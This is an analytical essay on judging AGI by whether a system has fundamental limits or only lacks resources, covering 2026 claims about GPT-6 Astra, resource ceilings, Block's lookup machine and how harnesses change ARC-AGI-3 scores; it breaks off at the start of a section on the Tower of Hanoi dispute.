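# Judging artificial general intelligence by whether a system has fundamental limits or only lacks compute and resources

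## What the test asks and why it arose

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with roughly the breadth of human cognitive ability. People disagree about how much breadth a system needs and how well it must perform, so they also disagree about whether AGI already exists. Under one proposed test, a system counts as AGI if it has no fundamental limit that prevents it from doing the hardest things people do, including tasks as different from each other as running a company and developing medicines. A limit is fundamental if overcoming it would require a new kind of system, rather than more compute, time, memory, data, money or access.

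A chess program can show both kinds of gap. With one second a move, it may lose to an opponent it would beat with a minute a move. This is a resource gap, a failure that the same kind of system would overcome with more resources, within a stated resource ceiling. The same program could not translate a letter, even with a year of calculation on faster chips, because nothing in it deals with words. This is a fundamental limit, a failure that no amount of resources up to the ceiling would remove without a new kind of system. The resource ceiling is the largest amount of each resource that the person applying the test allows.

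Real cases are rarely so clear. In September 2026, Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to move some old iTunes playlists to Spotify. The model finished the job, but Halperin had to "sit there babysitting it for three hours", according to Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. We can't tell from this anecdote whether better software around the model would have made the supervision unnecessary, or whether the model lacked an ability to stay on course that no such software could supply.

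### Basic terms

A model is the trained core of an AI system, a very large set of numbers fitted to data that turns an input into an output. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are large language models (LLMs), which first learn by predicting the next word in passages of text. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the stages of training to Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. Pre-training produces a base model that has learned a great deal about the world. Reinforcement learning then trains the model to apply that knowledge to problems, and a last round of work shapes its behaviour and makes it easier to use.

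Compute is the amount of calculation used to make a model (training compute) and to run it each time it is used (running compute). *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI calculation) at one site in Texas to train GPT-6 Astra, the model at the centre of the 2026 argument about AGI. As an example of running compute, Brockman told Kantrowitz about a physicist who gave a model a long-standing problem and had a solution 12 hours later. The difference matters for the test because if a longer run closes a gap, the existing model can already do the task. If only a larger training run closes it, the task needs a new model, though not necessarily a new kind of model.

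Scaling means adding compute and data, and making models larger, while keeping the basic method. Performance tends to improve in a regular way as developers do this, and they call the regularities scaling laws. Brockman discussed these laws in a conversation at an event held by the investment firm Sequoia Capital in April 2026 (*OpenAI's Greg Brockman*, 2026). He said that they are empirical and that nobody has a full theory of why they hold. He also said of the improvement that "there's no wall", which is a bolder claim, because it is hard to predict where a pattern might stop without a theory that explains it.

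A harness is the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts. It can change results a great deal. By Forlini's account, Astra scored far higher on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar situations, with an enhanced harness than with the standard one. A context window is the amount of text or other input that a model can take into account at once. A window too small for all of a firm's contracts looks like a simple lack of resources, and a harness can partly make up for it by letting the model write notes and read them later.

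### Generality and level

The idea that a system might be general and still perform badly is older than the test. In the 1990s, when AI research was at a low point, a small group of researchers began working under the name AGI. They expected machines to surpass human ability one day but saw nothing special about the human level. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (*Scientific American*, September 2026), Ben Goertzel, one of the group, told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point."

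Musser distinguishes a system's generality, which is how many kinds of task it can take on, from its level, which is how well it does each of them. People now tend to confuse the two. A pocket calculator performs at a superhuman level but has almost no generality. The first large language models were barely articulate but could attempt nearly anything a person could put into words.

On those grounds Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig of Stanford University argued in a 2023 essay that AGI had already arrived. The language models of the time could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas grants that a language model, like a chess engine, trains on a single task, but he holds that this task is special. To predict the next word in any passage, a model has to learn grammar and a good deal about the world, and it can then use that knowledge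 for other tasks. He calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it also gains much broader abilities.

Humans do not fit this view well. People with brain damage can lose the ability to speak or understand words and still do mathematics, play chess and compose music, so language in humans is a separate faculty rather than the gateway to the others. Agüera y Arcas answers that LLMs do not separate language from reasoning as cleanly. Musser notes that LLMs can also call on other programs where they are weak, which extends what they can do without changing the model.

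The test's forerunner is a 2023 essay that judged a system's generality by the range of tasks it could attempt and did not count poor performance against it. The test similarly sets aside shortages of compute and other resources. But poor performance can reflect a fundamental limit, since a system might attempt every task and stay mediocre at some of them however much compute it received. A system may also be unable to attempt a kind of task only because it lacks access. For about two years, Brockman explained in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, AI agents could work only with software for which somebody had written a connector, and programs without a suitable interface were "totally out of bounds". Astra can operate many such programs through the screen, as a person does. Even if everything in the 2023 essay is right, it shows only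 that language models can attempt a very wide range of tasks, which leaves open whether one could run a company well.

Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, disputes that resources can be set aside. Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to take in the whole Internet or use vast computing power on the simplest query. It would be more compact than a person, would have read far less, and would learn and reason better. If Bach is right, a system's need for so much data and compute is itself a sign that something is missing, and saying "it only needs more compute" describes the fault. A defender of the test can answer that it concerns what a system can do, not how efficiently. That answer seems sound as long as the resource ceiling is low enough to be meaningful, because without a ceiling almost any inefficiency could be counted as a lack of resources.

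### The dispute over scaling

The test appeals only to people who expect, at least to some degree, that more resources will close the gaps. In early 2025, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that human-level AI would not come "by just scaling up LLMs", and most academics in the field appeared to agree, as Fortune (2025) reported. But Brockman later told Kantrowitz that OpenAI had "definitively answered" the question of how far text models could go, and that they would go to AGI.

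The models of 2026 do far more than the ones LeCun was judging, but their success does not quite settle who was right, because developers changed their methods as well as adding compute. At the Sequoia event, Brockman called it "very simplified" to describe progress as an old neural network in a very large data centre. He pointed to the move from the LSTM, an earlier design for networks that process sequences, to the transformer, the design on which today's language models build. Someone who counts the transformer as a new kind of system will find fundamental limits throughout the recent history of AI, each later removed by engineers, while someone who counts it as a better version of the same kind will find hardly any. The test does not specify which changes make a system a new kind, so users have to decide that before looking at the results.

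### The company benchmark

The half of the test that concerns companies resembles a measure of AGI that the podcaster Lex Fridman proposed in March 2026, when he asked Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, how far off AGI was. According to Fortune (2026), the measure was an AI that could start and grow a technology business worth $1 billion. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East quotes Fridman as saying "billions" and adds that the system would also have to run the company. Huang replied, "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI." When Fridman asked whether an AI could really do this, Huang said, "It's possible. You said billion, and you didn't say forever."

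That last remark lowers the bar considerably. Judging by the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, Huang had in mind something like a social app that becomes an instant hit, attracts many users for a couple of months and fades. He then put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at "zero percent".

This says little about Fridman's measure, which a short-lived success might meet, but it bears directly on the test. A hundred thousand agents are a large addition of resources, and if they would have no chance of building a lasting company of that size, adding more would not close the gap. Taken literally, Huang's claim implies a fundamental limit, at least for agents of that kind and up to that number. Huang gave no argument for the zero, so it should be weighed as a passing opinion from someone who has run such a company for more than three decades. Still, Huang held in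 the same conversation that AGI had arrived and that a hundred thousand of its agents could not do his job.

### The September 2026 declarations

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, at first to a limited set of organisations. At a briefing for reporters, Brockman said of the arrival of AGI, "I think it might be about this model", and closed with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Brockman also said, "For me personally, I do think we're there", but left others to decide whether Astra qualified (TechRepublic, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived*). In April, at the Sequoia event, Brockman had put progress at "about 80% of the way there". Forlini reports that Brockman saw computer use, the ability to operate ordinary software, as a possible start of the new era. But Brockman did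 not say what the missing 20% was, or how anyone could check that Astra had supplied it. Shortly before the launch, Brockman had told Stratechery that AGI was "almost this blurry thing", and that OpenAI had early on expected a single moment on which everyone would agree, but this had not happened.

Huang followed on Sunday 6 September with a post on the social network X. "AGI has arrived" is the phrase that Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, puts in the headline. The post credited Astra with the achievement and mentioned its training on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips; Huang had deleted an earlier version that gave the number as 300,000. It made no mention of billion-dollar companies, as Roytburg points out. (Roytburg attributes that definition to Huang, though it was Fridman who proposed it.)

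The AI critic Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. The same question applies to Brockman, who told the Sequoia audience that OpenAI's business was to buy, rent and build compute and resell it at a margin. A financial incentive does not make a claim false. But two of the most prominent people to announce AGI sell compute, which is all that a system lacks under the test's more favourable verdict, so the evidence for that verdict should come from elsewhere.

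On 10 September the AGI Society, which promotes research on general intelligence, set out to check both statements against the published results for Astra. It found in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither Huang nor Brockman had given a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence. No result could therefore contradict either statement. Information Age reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", though he also thought it was "sort of" here, or at least close.

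### Who proposed the test

A test built on real tasks, such as creating companies and medicines, seems to remedy this vagueness. Both kinds of work are long and varied, and they matter to people who have no interest in benchmarks. But both take years, so a verdict has to wait. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that Astra could in theory build a billion-dollar company, but that until somebody sees such a business, built by one person with a model or by an agent alone, "it's a hypothetical". Somebody who asks only whether the remaining obstacles are fundamental can give a verdict now, but it rests partly on argument rather than on demonstrated ability, meaning what people have observed a system do under stated conditions.

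The medicines half is harder to trace than the company half. Huang told Fridman that the end of disease was "a reasonable thing to expect", and that understanding the "biological machine" was probably five years away. These were hopes for the technology, and he did not offer them as a test for AGI.

The full test, which combines the examples of companies and medicines with the question of fundamental limits, has no identifiable author. It is best understood as a form of argument that anyone can use. There is therefore no original text that defines what "fundamental" covers, how much extra compute is fair, or whether a company that lasts two months counts. Each person who uses the test has to decide these points, and two people who decide them differently can reach opposite verdicts on the same system even if they agree on the facts.

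## How to state the test so that a system could fail it

Anyone who applies the test must specify four things in advance: which system they are testing, which tasks it must do and what counts as success, how much compute and other resources it may use, and how much people may help. If the tester leaves any of these open, a defender can explain away every failure, for example by saying that a newer model would not have lost money or that the system would have recovered with another year. Each explanation may be true, but if the tester accepts them all, no system can fail, and passing is not evidence of general intelligence.

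### The definition

A resource level r is a particular amount of compute, time, memory, data, money and access. P(r) is the chance that the system completes the task at level r, p is the minimum chance the standard requires, and R is the ceiling on each resource. The system has a gap if P(r) < p at its current resources. The gap is a resource gap if P(r) ≥ p for at least one r that stays within R for every resource, and a fundamental limit if P(r) < p for every such r.

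Halperin's playlists can serve as an example, with invented figures. A user might require GPT-5.6, with its ordinary harness, to move a person's playlists without an error in 95% of cases, within a day, for at most $50, and with no human help beyond logging in. If the model succeeds in 60% of cases when it has an hour and 96% when it has the whole day to check its work, it had a resource gap. If no permitted amount of time and money gets it past 70%, it has a fundamental limit. A defender who replies that $5,000 would have been enough is proposing a different test, which may also be a good one.

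The definition uses a chance of success because a model can respond differently to the same request, so a single success may be luck. Repeated attempts are then a resource. A system that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 95% chance of at least one success in 300 independent attempts, since 1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95. Repeated attempts help when successes are easy to identify, as when a computer checks a formal proof. They help much less with building a company, because each attempt takes years and capital.

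Whether a limit is fundamental therefore always depends on the resource ceiling. Raising the ceiling can turn a fundamental limit into a resource gap but never the reverse, because it only adds resource levels at which the system might succeed. Raising the standard for success can only change verdicts in the opposite direction.

The definition needs only a success rate at a named task, so it does not assume that intelligence comes in amounts. Sam Altman has written that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, objects that nobody has shown intelligence to be a quantity in the way that length and mass are. An IQ score ranks a person within a group, on a scale with no zero, so a score of 140 does not mean twice the intelligence of a score of 70. Predicting from a smooth rise in "intelligence"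 that systems will succeed at running companies does require intelligence to be a quantity, and I expect Brock's objection to be hard to answer there.

### The system on trial

The choice of system determines what counts as evidence. Within days of the September declarations, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which asks whether the standard equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. According to OpenAI, an internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. The proof was still subject to independent scrutiny on 10 September. The AGI Society pointed out that Astra has not necessarily shown every ability that several AI systems have shown between them.

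If Astra is the system being tested, the proof, supposing it holds up, is evidence that Astra can formalise and check a hard argument, but not that it could have found one. The stronger model may differ from Astra in size, training or design, and any of these could have supplied what Astra lacks. If the stronger model is simply Astra with more resources, the proof would suggest that Astra has only a resource gap, but outsiders cannot check whether the two models are of the same kind. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI was not discussing Astra's "internal details and architectures".

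A user can instead test a wider class of systems, such as every model that OpenAI could build with its present methods. The proof then counts, and training compute becomes one of the resources under the ceiling. But the result would apply to the whole class, and the user would have to specify beforehand which changes of method still keep a model in it.

Even naming a single model does not specify the system precisely enough. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests, according to the AGI Society. A user who tests Astra only with the standard harness would find a large gap that a modest piece of software closes. For Brockman, whether a system stores what it learns in its weights (the numbers that make up the model) or in a scratchpad is one of the "details", and what matters is whether the whole system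 can learn and adapt. That seems the right approach for a test of what systems can do, provided that the harness does not contain a solution to the task that people wrote in advance.

### Why the test needs a ceiling

In a 1981 paper, *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that converses by retrieval alone. Its programmers list every exchange that two people could type in an hour and keep those in which one side's replies make sense. When somebody types an opening sentence, the machine finds the stored exchanges that begin with it, picks one at random and types out the next line. After the person replies, it looks for exchanges that begin with all three lines, and so on. It always gives a sensible answer without working anything out, and Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster".

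The list is finite but enormous. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10^4 choices for each word, so an exchange of 1,000 words has (10^4)^1000 = 10^4000 possible strings. Even if only one string in 10^3000 made sense, 10^1000 would remain. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms, so a table with one entry for every atom would cover all possible exchanges of just 20 words. Block mentions Basic English, which has only 850 words, but that vocabulary still gives about 10^2929 strings of 1,000 words.

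The same method would work for more than conversation. Block argues that sensations and movements also come down to a finite number of possibilities over a finite time, so a table could hold a suitable response to every situation a robot might meet. It could also hold a good decision for every situation a chief executive might meet in ten years. If the test sets no ceiling on resources, a machine that only looks things up has no fundamental limit at running a company, because it lacks only memory and programming time. Its limit becomes fundamental if the test sets any ceiling that fits inside the universe.

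Block knew that the table was too big to build, at least with ordinary matter, but replied that the machine only had to be logically possible. He meant it to show that a system can be capable of sensible replies without being intelligent, and that how it produces its behaviour also matters. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, disputes this and argues that the machine's lack of intelligence lies in its linguistic behaviour. The test for AGI does not depend on who is right, because it concerns what a system can do in the actual world, where the table's size rules the machine out.

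AIXI, an ideal agent defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, is a far more sophisticated example of the same point. It considers every program that could have produced its observations, and gives each one a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, so simpler explanations count for more. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because the calculation covers infinitely many programs and no general method can tell which of them will ever finish. Hutter also described a reduced version that considers only programs of up to l bits and runs each for at most t steps. A computer could in principle run this version, but each action would take about t × 2^l steps, and 2^l is about 10^301 when l is 1,000.

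AIXI is closely related to Shane Legg and Hutter's "universal intelligence", a measure of how well an agent achieves its goals across all computable environments. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) rejects universal intelligence as a goal for AI because no system with finite resources could do well across such a vast range.

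### How fast the required resources grow

Block's table quickly becomes infeasible because each added word multiplies its size by 10,000. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, argues that such growth matters to philosophy as well as to engineering. Complexity theory studies how the resources needed for a problem increase with its size, n. If they grow as n², doubling n quadruples them. If they grow as 2^n, adding one to n doubles them. Aaronson considers the gap between these growth rates so vast that it amounts to a difference in kind, like the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book.

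Aaronson applies this to the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a program and tries to tell which is which. People decide that somebody is conscious after a limited amount of interaction, and Aaronson suggests 10^20 bits as a generous upper bound. A finite table could contain a reply to every possible conversation up to that length. So if a fundamental limit prevents computers from passing, that limit cannot be uncomputability.

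A sceptic could still claim that any program able to pass would need resources that grow exponentially with the length of the conversation, so nothing much better than the giant table exists. If so, no computer within the observable universe could simulate a human brain. Aaronson sees no compelling evidence for this claim, but it is meaningful, and it is about resources. He adds that even if it were true, mathematicians would have little hope of proving it, since they cannot yet prove simpler conjectures about computational difficulty. Anyone who asserts a fundamental limit will therefore usually have to argue from experiments, although some narrower proofs exist for particular model designs.

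The mathematician Gil Kalai suggested a variation to Aaronson, in which an efficient program that passes the test may exist, but finding it would take exponential resources. For modern AI, this corresponds to a model that would take little compute to run but more compute to train than anyone can obtain. The ceiling should therefore set separate limits on training compute and running compute.

Growth rates cannot replace the ceiling, because real tasks have a particular size. Aaronson notes that a method taking 1.00000001^n steps would be much faster in practice than one taking n^10000, even though only the first is exponential. The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon held that the task of intelligence is to avert an exponential explosion of search, and Block asks whether this means avoiding the explosion or only postponing it. If postponing it is enough, a variant of the lookup machine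 might qualify as intelligent in a short conversation. If a system must avoid it altogether, people might not qualify, since human minds may also just postpone it for long enough.

If the test states a ceiling, a system only has to postpone running out of resources until it completes the task. It can pass even if it would fail at a task ten times as long. The rate at which its resource use grows is still evidence of whether it will pass. If the resources needed for a company simulation double with each extra simulated week, a system that can complete a month-long simulation is unlikely to complete a ten-year one.

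### LeCun and Hassabis on general intelligence

A public argument in December 2025 was largely about whether to assume a ceiling. Yann LeCun said on the podcast The Information Bottleneck that "there is no such thing as general intelligence", as reported in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He thinks human intelligence is highly specialised and its generality is an illusion. People are bad at chess, for instance, because they lack the memory to search through the possible moves. The psychologist Alison Gopnik had also denied that general intelligence exists, in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*. She argued that different problems need different abilities, which can conflict. Young children, for example, learn flexibly but plan poorly for the long term.

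Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but said the architecture of a general system is, in theory, "capable of learning anything computable given enough time and memory (and data)". He called both the human brain and AI foundation models approximate Turing machines, after Alan Turing's idealised computer, whose unlimited memory lets it carry out any computation. He also found it amazing that people had invented chess, science and the 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

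Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, set out LeCun's side of the argument at greater length in their February 2026 paper. They doubt that the brain is even approximately Turing-complete, meaning able in principle to carry out any computation. Even if it is, they argue, people with finite memory, time and attention can handle "only a tiny sliver of possible problems", and people feel general because they cannot perceive their blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good only by human standards, since programs that play far better are no longer hard to write.

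Hassabis was describing what a system could learn with unlimited resources, while LeCun was describing what it can do with limited ones. For this test, LeCun is right that the limits matter. An ordinary laptop with unlimited storage and time could also run any learning program loaded onto it, and few people would call the laptop AGI. Hassabis does not seem to think that approximating a Turing machine is sufficient either. In January 2026, a month after describing foundation models as approximate Turing machines, he said the AI systems of the time were "nowhere near" human-level AGI, according to Fortune (2026).

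LeCun's conclusion is less useful here. Almost all possible problems, such as memorising arbitrary tables of numbers, interest nobody, and failing at them does not prevent anyone from developing a medicine. The tiny fraction of problems that people can handle includes running companies and developing medicines. Goldfeder and colleagues also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no single learning method works best on every problem, but a system can pass a test on a few named tasks without being the best at everything.

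The user still has to choose a number for the ceiling, which can be too low as well as too high. With a ceiling of one second a move, the chess program in the first section would count as fundamentally limited against an opponent it could beat with a minute a move. A sensible starting point is the money, years and staff that people use for the same task, perhaps with a stated multiple for compute. Someone interested in what AI will do soon might instead use what a developer could buy within two years. Each resource needs its own figure, because extra compute does not give a system a bank account or permission to test a drug on patients.

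### Tasks, standards and the human comparison

Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of AGI by whether a system must be able to do tasks immediately or only to learn them, and by how wide the range of tasks is, from anything at all to the important things that humans can do. The test for companies and medicines is at the narrow end of that range. It leaves the question about learning open, so anyone using the test should state whether the system may practise first and whether the practice counts towards the ceiling.

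A short list of tasks makes the test easier to carry out. Goldfeder and colleagues complain that nobody could finish checking whether a system meets OpenAI's definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", because the set of tasks keeps growing. Google DeepMind researchers proposed a scale of AGI levels in 2023 but, as Scientific American noted, did not specify which tasks to use, how many a general system must master or how to set the human benchmark. Naming two tasks avoids a growing or unspecified set, but two tasks are a small sample of what people do.

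Each task then needs a measure of success. Money is easy to count but isn't enough by itself, because economic value depends on demand as well as on the thing for sale. Brock cites a report that a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft tied AGI to about $100 billion in profits, and points out that a firm could earn that much from a product nobody would call a mind. A standard for running a company should therefore also cover how the system ran it, such as whether it kept its commitments and recovered from setbacks.

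The standard depends most on which humans the system is compared with. Some definitions use an ordinary person, while one that Goldfeder and colleagues quote requires the versatility and proficiency of "a well-educated adult". Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reported on a commentary in Nature in which Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued that AI systems are already generally intelligent "by reasonable standards" if comparisons are fair and not biased towards humans. A typical adult could not build a large company, so if failure at this showed a lack of general intelligence, almost everybody would lack it. Comparing a system with a typical adult requires easier tasks, such as keeping a small shop going for a year.

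An expert is a better comparison for running an established company, since individuals do that for a living. Experts often fail too, so the system should only have to succeed as often as they would with the same resources. If one in ten experienced founders would reach the target, a system that reached it 10% of the time would meet the standard. This would be hard to verify. Telling a 10% success rate from a 5% one takes nearly 200 attempts at conventional levels of statistical confidence, so one success or failure, however spectacular, would be weak evidence.

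For medicines, the system should be compared with an organisation, because taking a drug from an idea to patients normally requires many specialists. The ceiling on resources has to match, so a system that must equal a drug company should be allowed many copies of itself and a drug company's budget. If it has only one person's budget, we learn little from its failure. Huang's remark about 100,000 agents and Nvidia at least met this condition, because it compared a large group of agents with a large firm.

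As the test is usually worded, it seems best to compare the system with an expert when the task is running a company, and with an organisation when the task is building a very large company or developing a medicine. A system could fail to meet this high standard and still match a typical adult across a wide range of work, which is all that some definitions of AGI require.

### Human help

Block's paper also describes a man named Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once and seems brilliant against both because he copies each one's moves and plays them against the other. Block argues that these games are no evidence of Jones's own ability, because a performance is misleading to the degree that it echoes somebody else's intelligence. The same problem arises when a system runs a company while an experienced manager quietly corrects its plans.

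Training does not count as help in this sense. Block grants that if engineers give a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, the intelligence it shows is its own, just as a person's intelligence is their own whatever their parents contributed. The same should hold when other AI models do some of the teaching. Axios reports that other models helped supervise Astra's training. The lookup machine is different because its programmers wrote the exact replies it gives.

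Stored instructions lie somewhere in between. OpenAI's staff had written "skills" for their models, which are guides to doing particular jobs at the company properly. Brockman told Stratechery that a number of these now make Astra perform worse, because it finds better approaches by itself. If a system does as well without such guides, its ability doesn't come from them. A user can easily check this by removing them before the trial.

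Banning all help would be unfair, since no chief executive works alone. A system may need people to sign documents, visit a factory or carry out an experiment, and it could reasonably hire them with money within the ceiling. But if it hired a talented manager and left every decision to that person, it would be repeating Jones's trick. The user should therefore list the decisions that the system must make itself, such as what to sell, whom to hire and when to change course, and record each time a person makes one of them instead.

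Where the record is unclear, the user can replace the experienced assistant with a novice. If the company does just as well, the first assistant was probably providing only physical help and access. If the company starts to fail, some of the ability it had shown belonged to the first assistant.

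## How to tell a fundamental limit from a shortage of resources

A resource shortage is much easier to establish than a fundamental limit, because nobody can test a system at every permitted level of resources. If the system reaches an adequate success rate at any permitted level, it lacked only resources. Repeated failures can't conclusively establish a fundamental limit, since some untried combination of resources might have worked. Mathematical proofs can rule out that possibility for some narrow model designs, but for any other system the evidence for a fundamental limit depends on how thoroughly testers have tried to make the system succeed.

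It makes sense to start with the attempts that take the least effort. The tester gives the system more of one resource while holding the others fixed, and plots success against the amount. If success levels off too low, the tester changes the harness. If that fails too, the tester splits the task into parts, finds out which ones go wrong, and repeats those to see whether the system makes the same mistakes each time.

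### Varying one resource

The compute used to run a model is usually the easiest resource to vary, because many models have a setting for how much they reason before they act. For example, ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort with two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of unfamiliar situations that it runs. The benchmark consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to discover both the rules and the goal. The score compares the number of actions a system needs with a human baseline, so it isn't quite a success rate. ARC Prize published the scores and total costs in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

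| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| high | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| xhigh | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| max | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

A plateau supports only the conclusion that the resource being varied is not the one the system lacks. With the standard harness, Astra's score climbed steeply from low to high effort, then gained only 4.5 and 3.4 points at the next two settings and appeared to be levelling off in the sixties. More reasoning may well not have brought it near the top with that harness, but with the other harness Astra scored at least 96.7% at every setting.

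A score that rises with added resources is better evidence of a resource shortage, but only within the measured range. Astra gained 16.2 points between medium and high effort. Two more gains of that size would have taken it to about 87%, but it scored 62.7% at the top setting.

The choice of resource for the horizontal axis also matters. When the standard results are plotted against money instead of effort, the trend is almost reversed, with the most expensive run scoring 35.2% and the cheapest 62.7%. This is likely because a struggling system takes more turns, so its total cost is partly a result of failure. The tester should plot scores against the budget the system was allowed and separately report what it spent.

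Scores near zero are even harder to interpret. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, an earlier ARC Prize report, gives scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for those two models. At that level a system that lacks one ability looks the same as a system that lacks ten, so ARC Prize's staff read 160 replays and reasoning traces to see how the attempts went. Small samples add to the difficulty, because a system that succeeds 11% of the time will still fail all of 25 attempts about one time in 20.

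### Changing the harness

An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done badly on ARC-AGI-3, which puzzled OpenAI's researchers because it had finished the game Pokémon FireRed. In July 2026, OpenAI worked out that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game afresh each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters.

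The researchers turned on two settings that OpenAI uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. On the benchmark's public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output.

ARC Prize's second harness does the same two things for Astra. At maximum effort, the score rose from 62.7% to 98.6% and the cost fell by a third. (The 99.9% in OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, is the result at high effort.) So the first score was a fair measurement of Astra with a poor memory of its own thinking, but weak evidence about whether Astra could learn the games. Astra closed the gap without retraining and for less money, so what it had lacked was a resource, namely memory. A person who forgot everything after each move except a few jotted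 notes would probably do worse too. The memory this harness provides lasts only as long as the run, and whether a harness can also provide lasting memory is a separate question.

ARC Prize considers the standard result valid because it wants models from different companies to face the same conditions, and it believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under them. A tester who agrees can fairly say that Astra still has a gap in deciding what to write down for itself. The gap seems to have persisted in OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra, which reached 100% by December, but again only with the special harness (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). But keeping good notes is a different task from learning an unfamiliar game, and the tester should say beforehand which of the two the test is meant to measure.

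### Whether a harness smuggles in human design

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* states the obvious objection in its title. People build harnesses, and an elaborate enough one could do the hard part of a task and leave the model only the easy parts, in which case a high score would mostly reflect the engineers' work.

A harness can count as part of the system as long as it contains no ready-made solution, so the tester has to check what it contains. The AI researcher Lawrence Chan took a similar view of harnesses in 2025, pointing out that even ordinary chatbots come with a code interpreter and internet access, The Decoder reported.

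The harness that preserved Astra's reasoning passes this test fairly easily. It returns the model's earlier reasoning to it and condenses long conversations, and ARC Prize's description mentions no hints about the games. Engineers designed the harness, but it provides a general way to remember and doesn't solve any particular game.

The tester can also put a weaker model into the same harness. In OpenAI's experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol had retained reasoning and compaction but reached only 38.3%. The comparison isn't exact, because OpenAI used the public games and its own version of the harness, but it suggests that these two features alone are far from enough to solve the games.

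A high score from the weaker model would have been harder to interpret. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 with the harness and 30.16% without it. Either the harness supplies some of the necessary ability, or Opus 5 already had that ability and lacked a way to use it. To find out which, someone would have to read the code or test the harness on games its makers had never seen. New games would also guard against overfitting, since a developer who tries twenty harnesses and keeps the best may have fitted it to the benchmark without writing any answers into it.

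Tools that the model makes for itself are less of a concern. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it execute code. Astra wrote programs for each game, including one to find routes through a maze and another to model the patrols moving through it. Because Astra wrote them itself, these programs count as part of the system's performance. But they make the comparison with people unfair, since the roughly 500 members of the public who set the human baseline had no code interpreter.

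Even a near-perfect score with an unobjectionable harness supports only limited conclusions. ARC Prize said when it launched the benchmark that saturating it would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and repeated this about Astra. The games have fixed mechanics and definite goals, unlike most real work. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the result impressive but said nobody yet knew how robust the ability was. The result does refute ARC Prize's prediction that AI systems would go on needing more actions than people to learn a game. At maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

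### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

A 2025 dispute involving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle raised the same distinction between what a model can do and what the set-up allows it to do. The puzzle has three pegs, with disks stacked on the first from largest at the bottom to smallest at the top. The player has to move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves while the rules stay the same.

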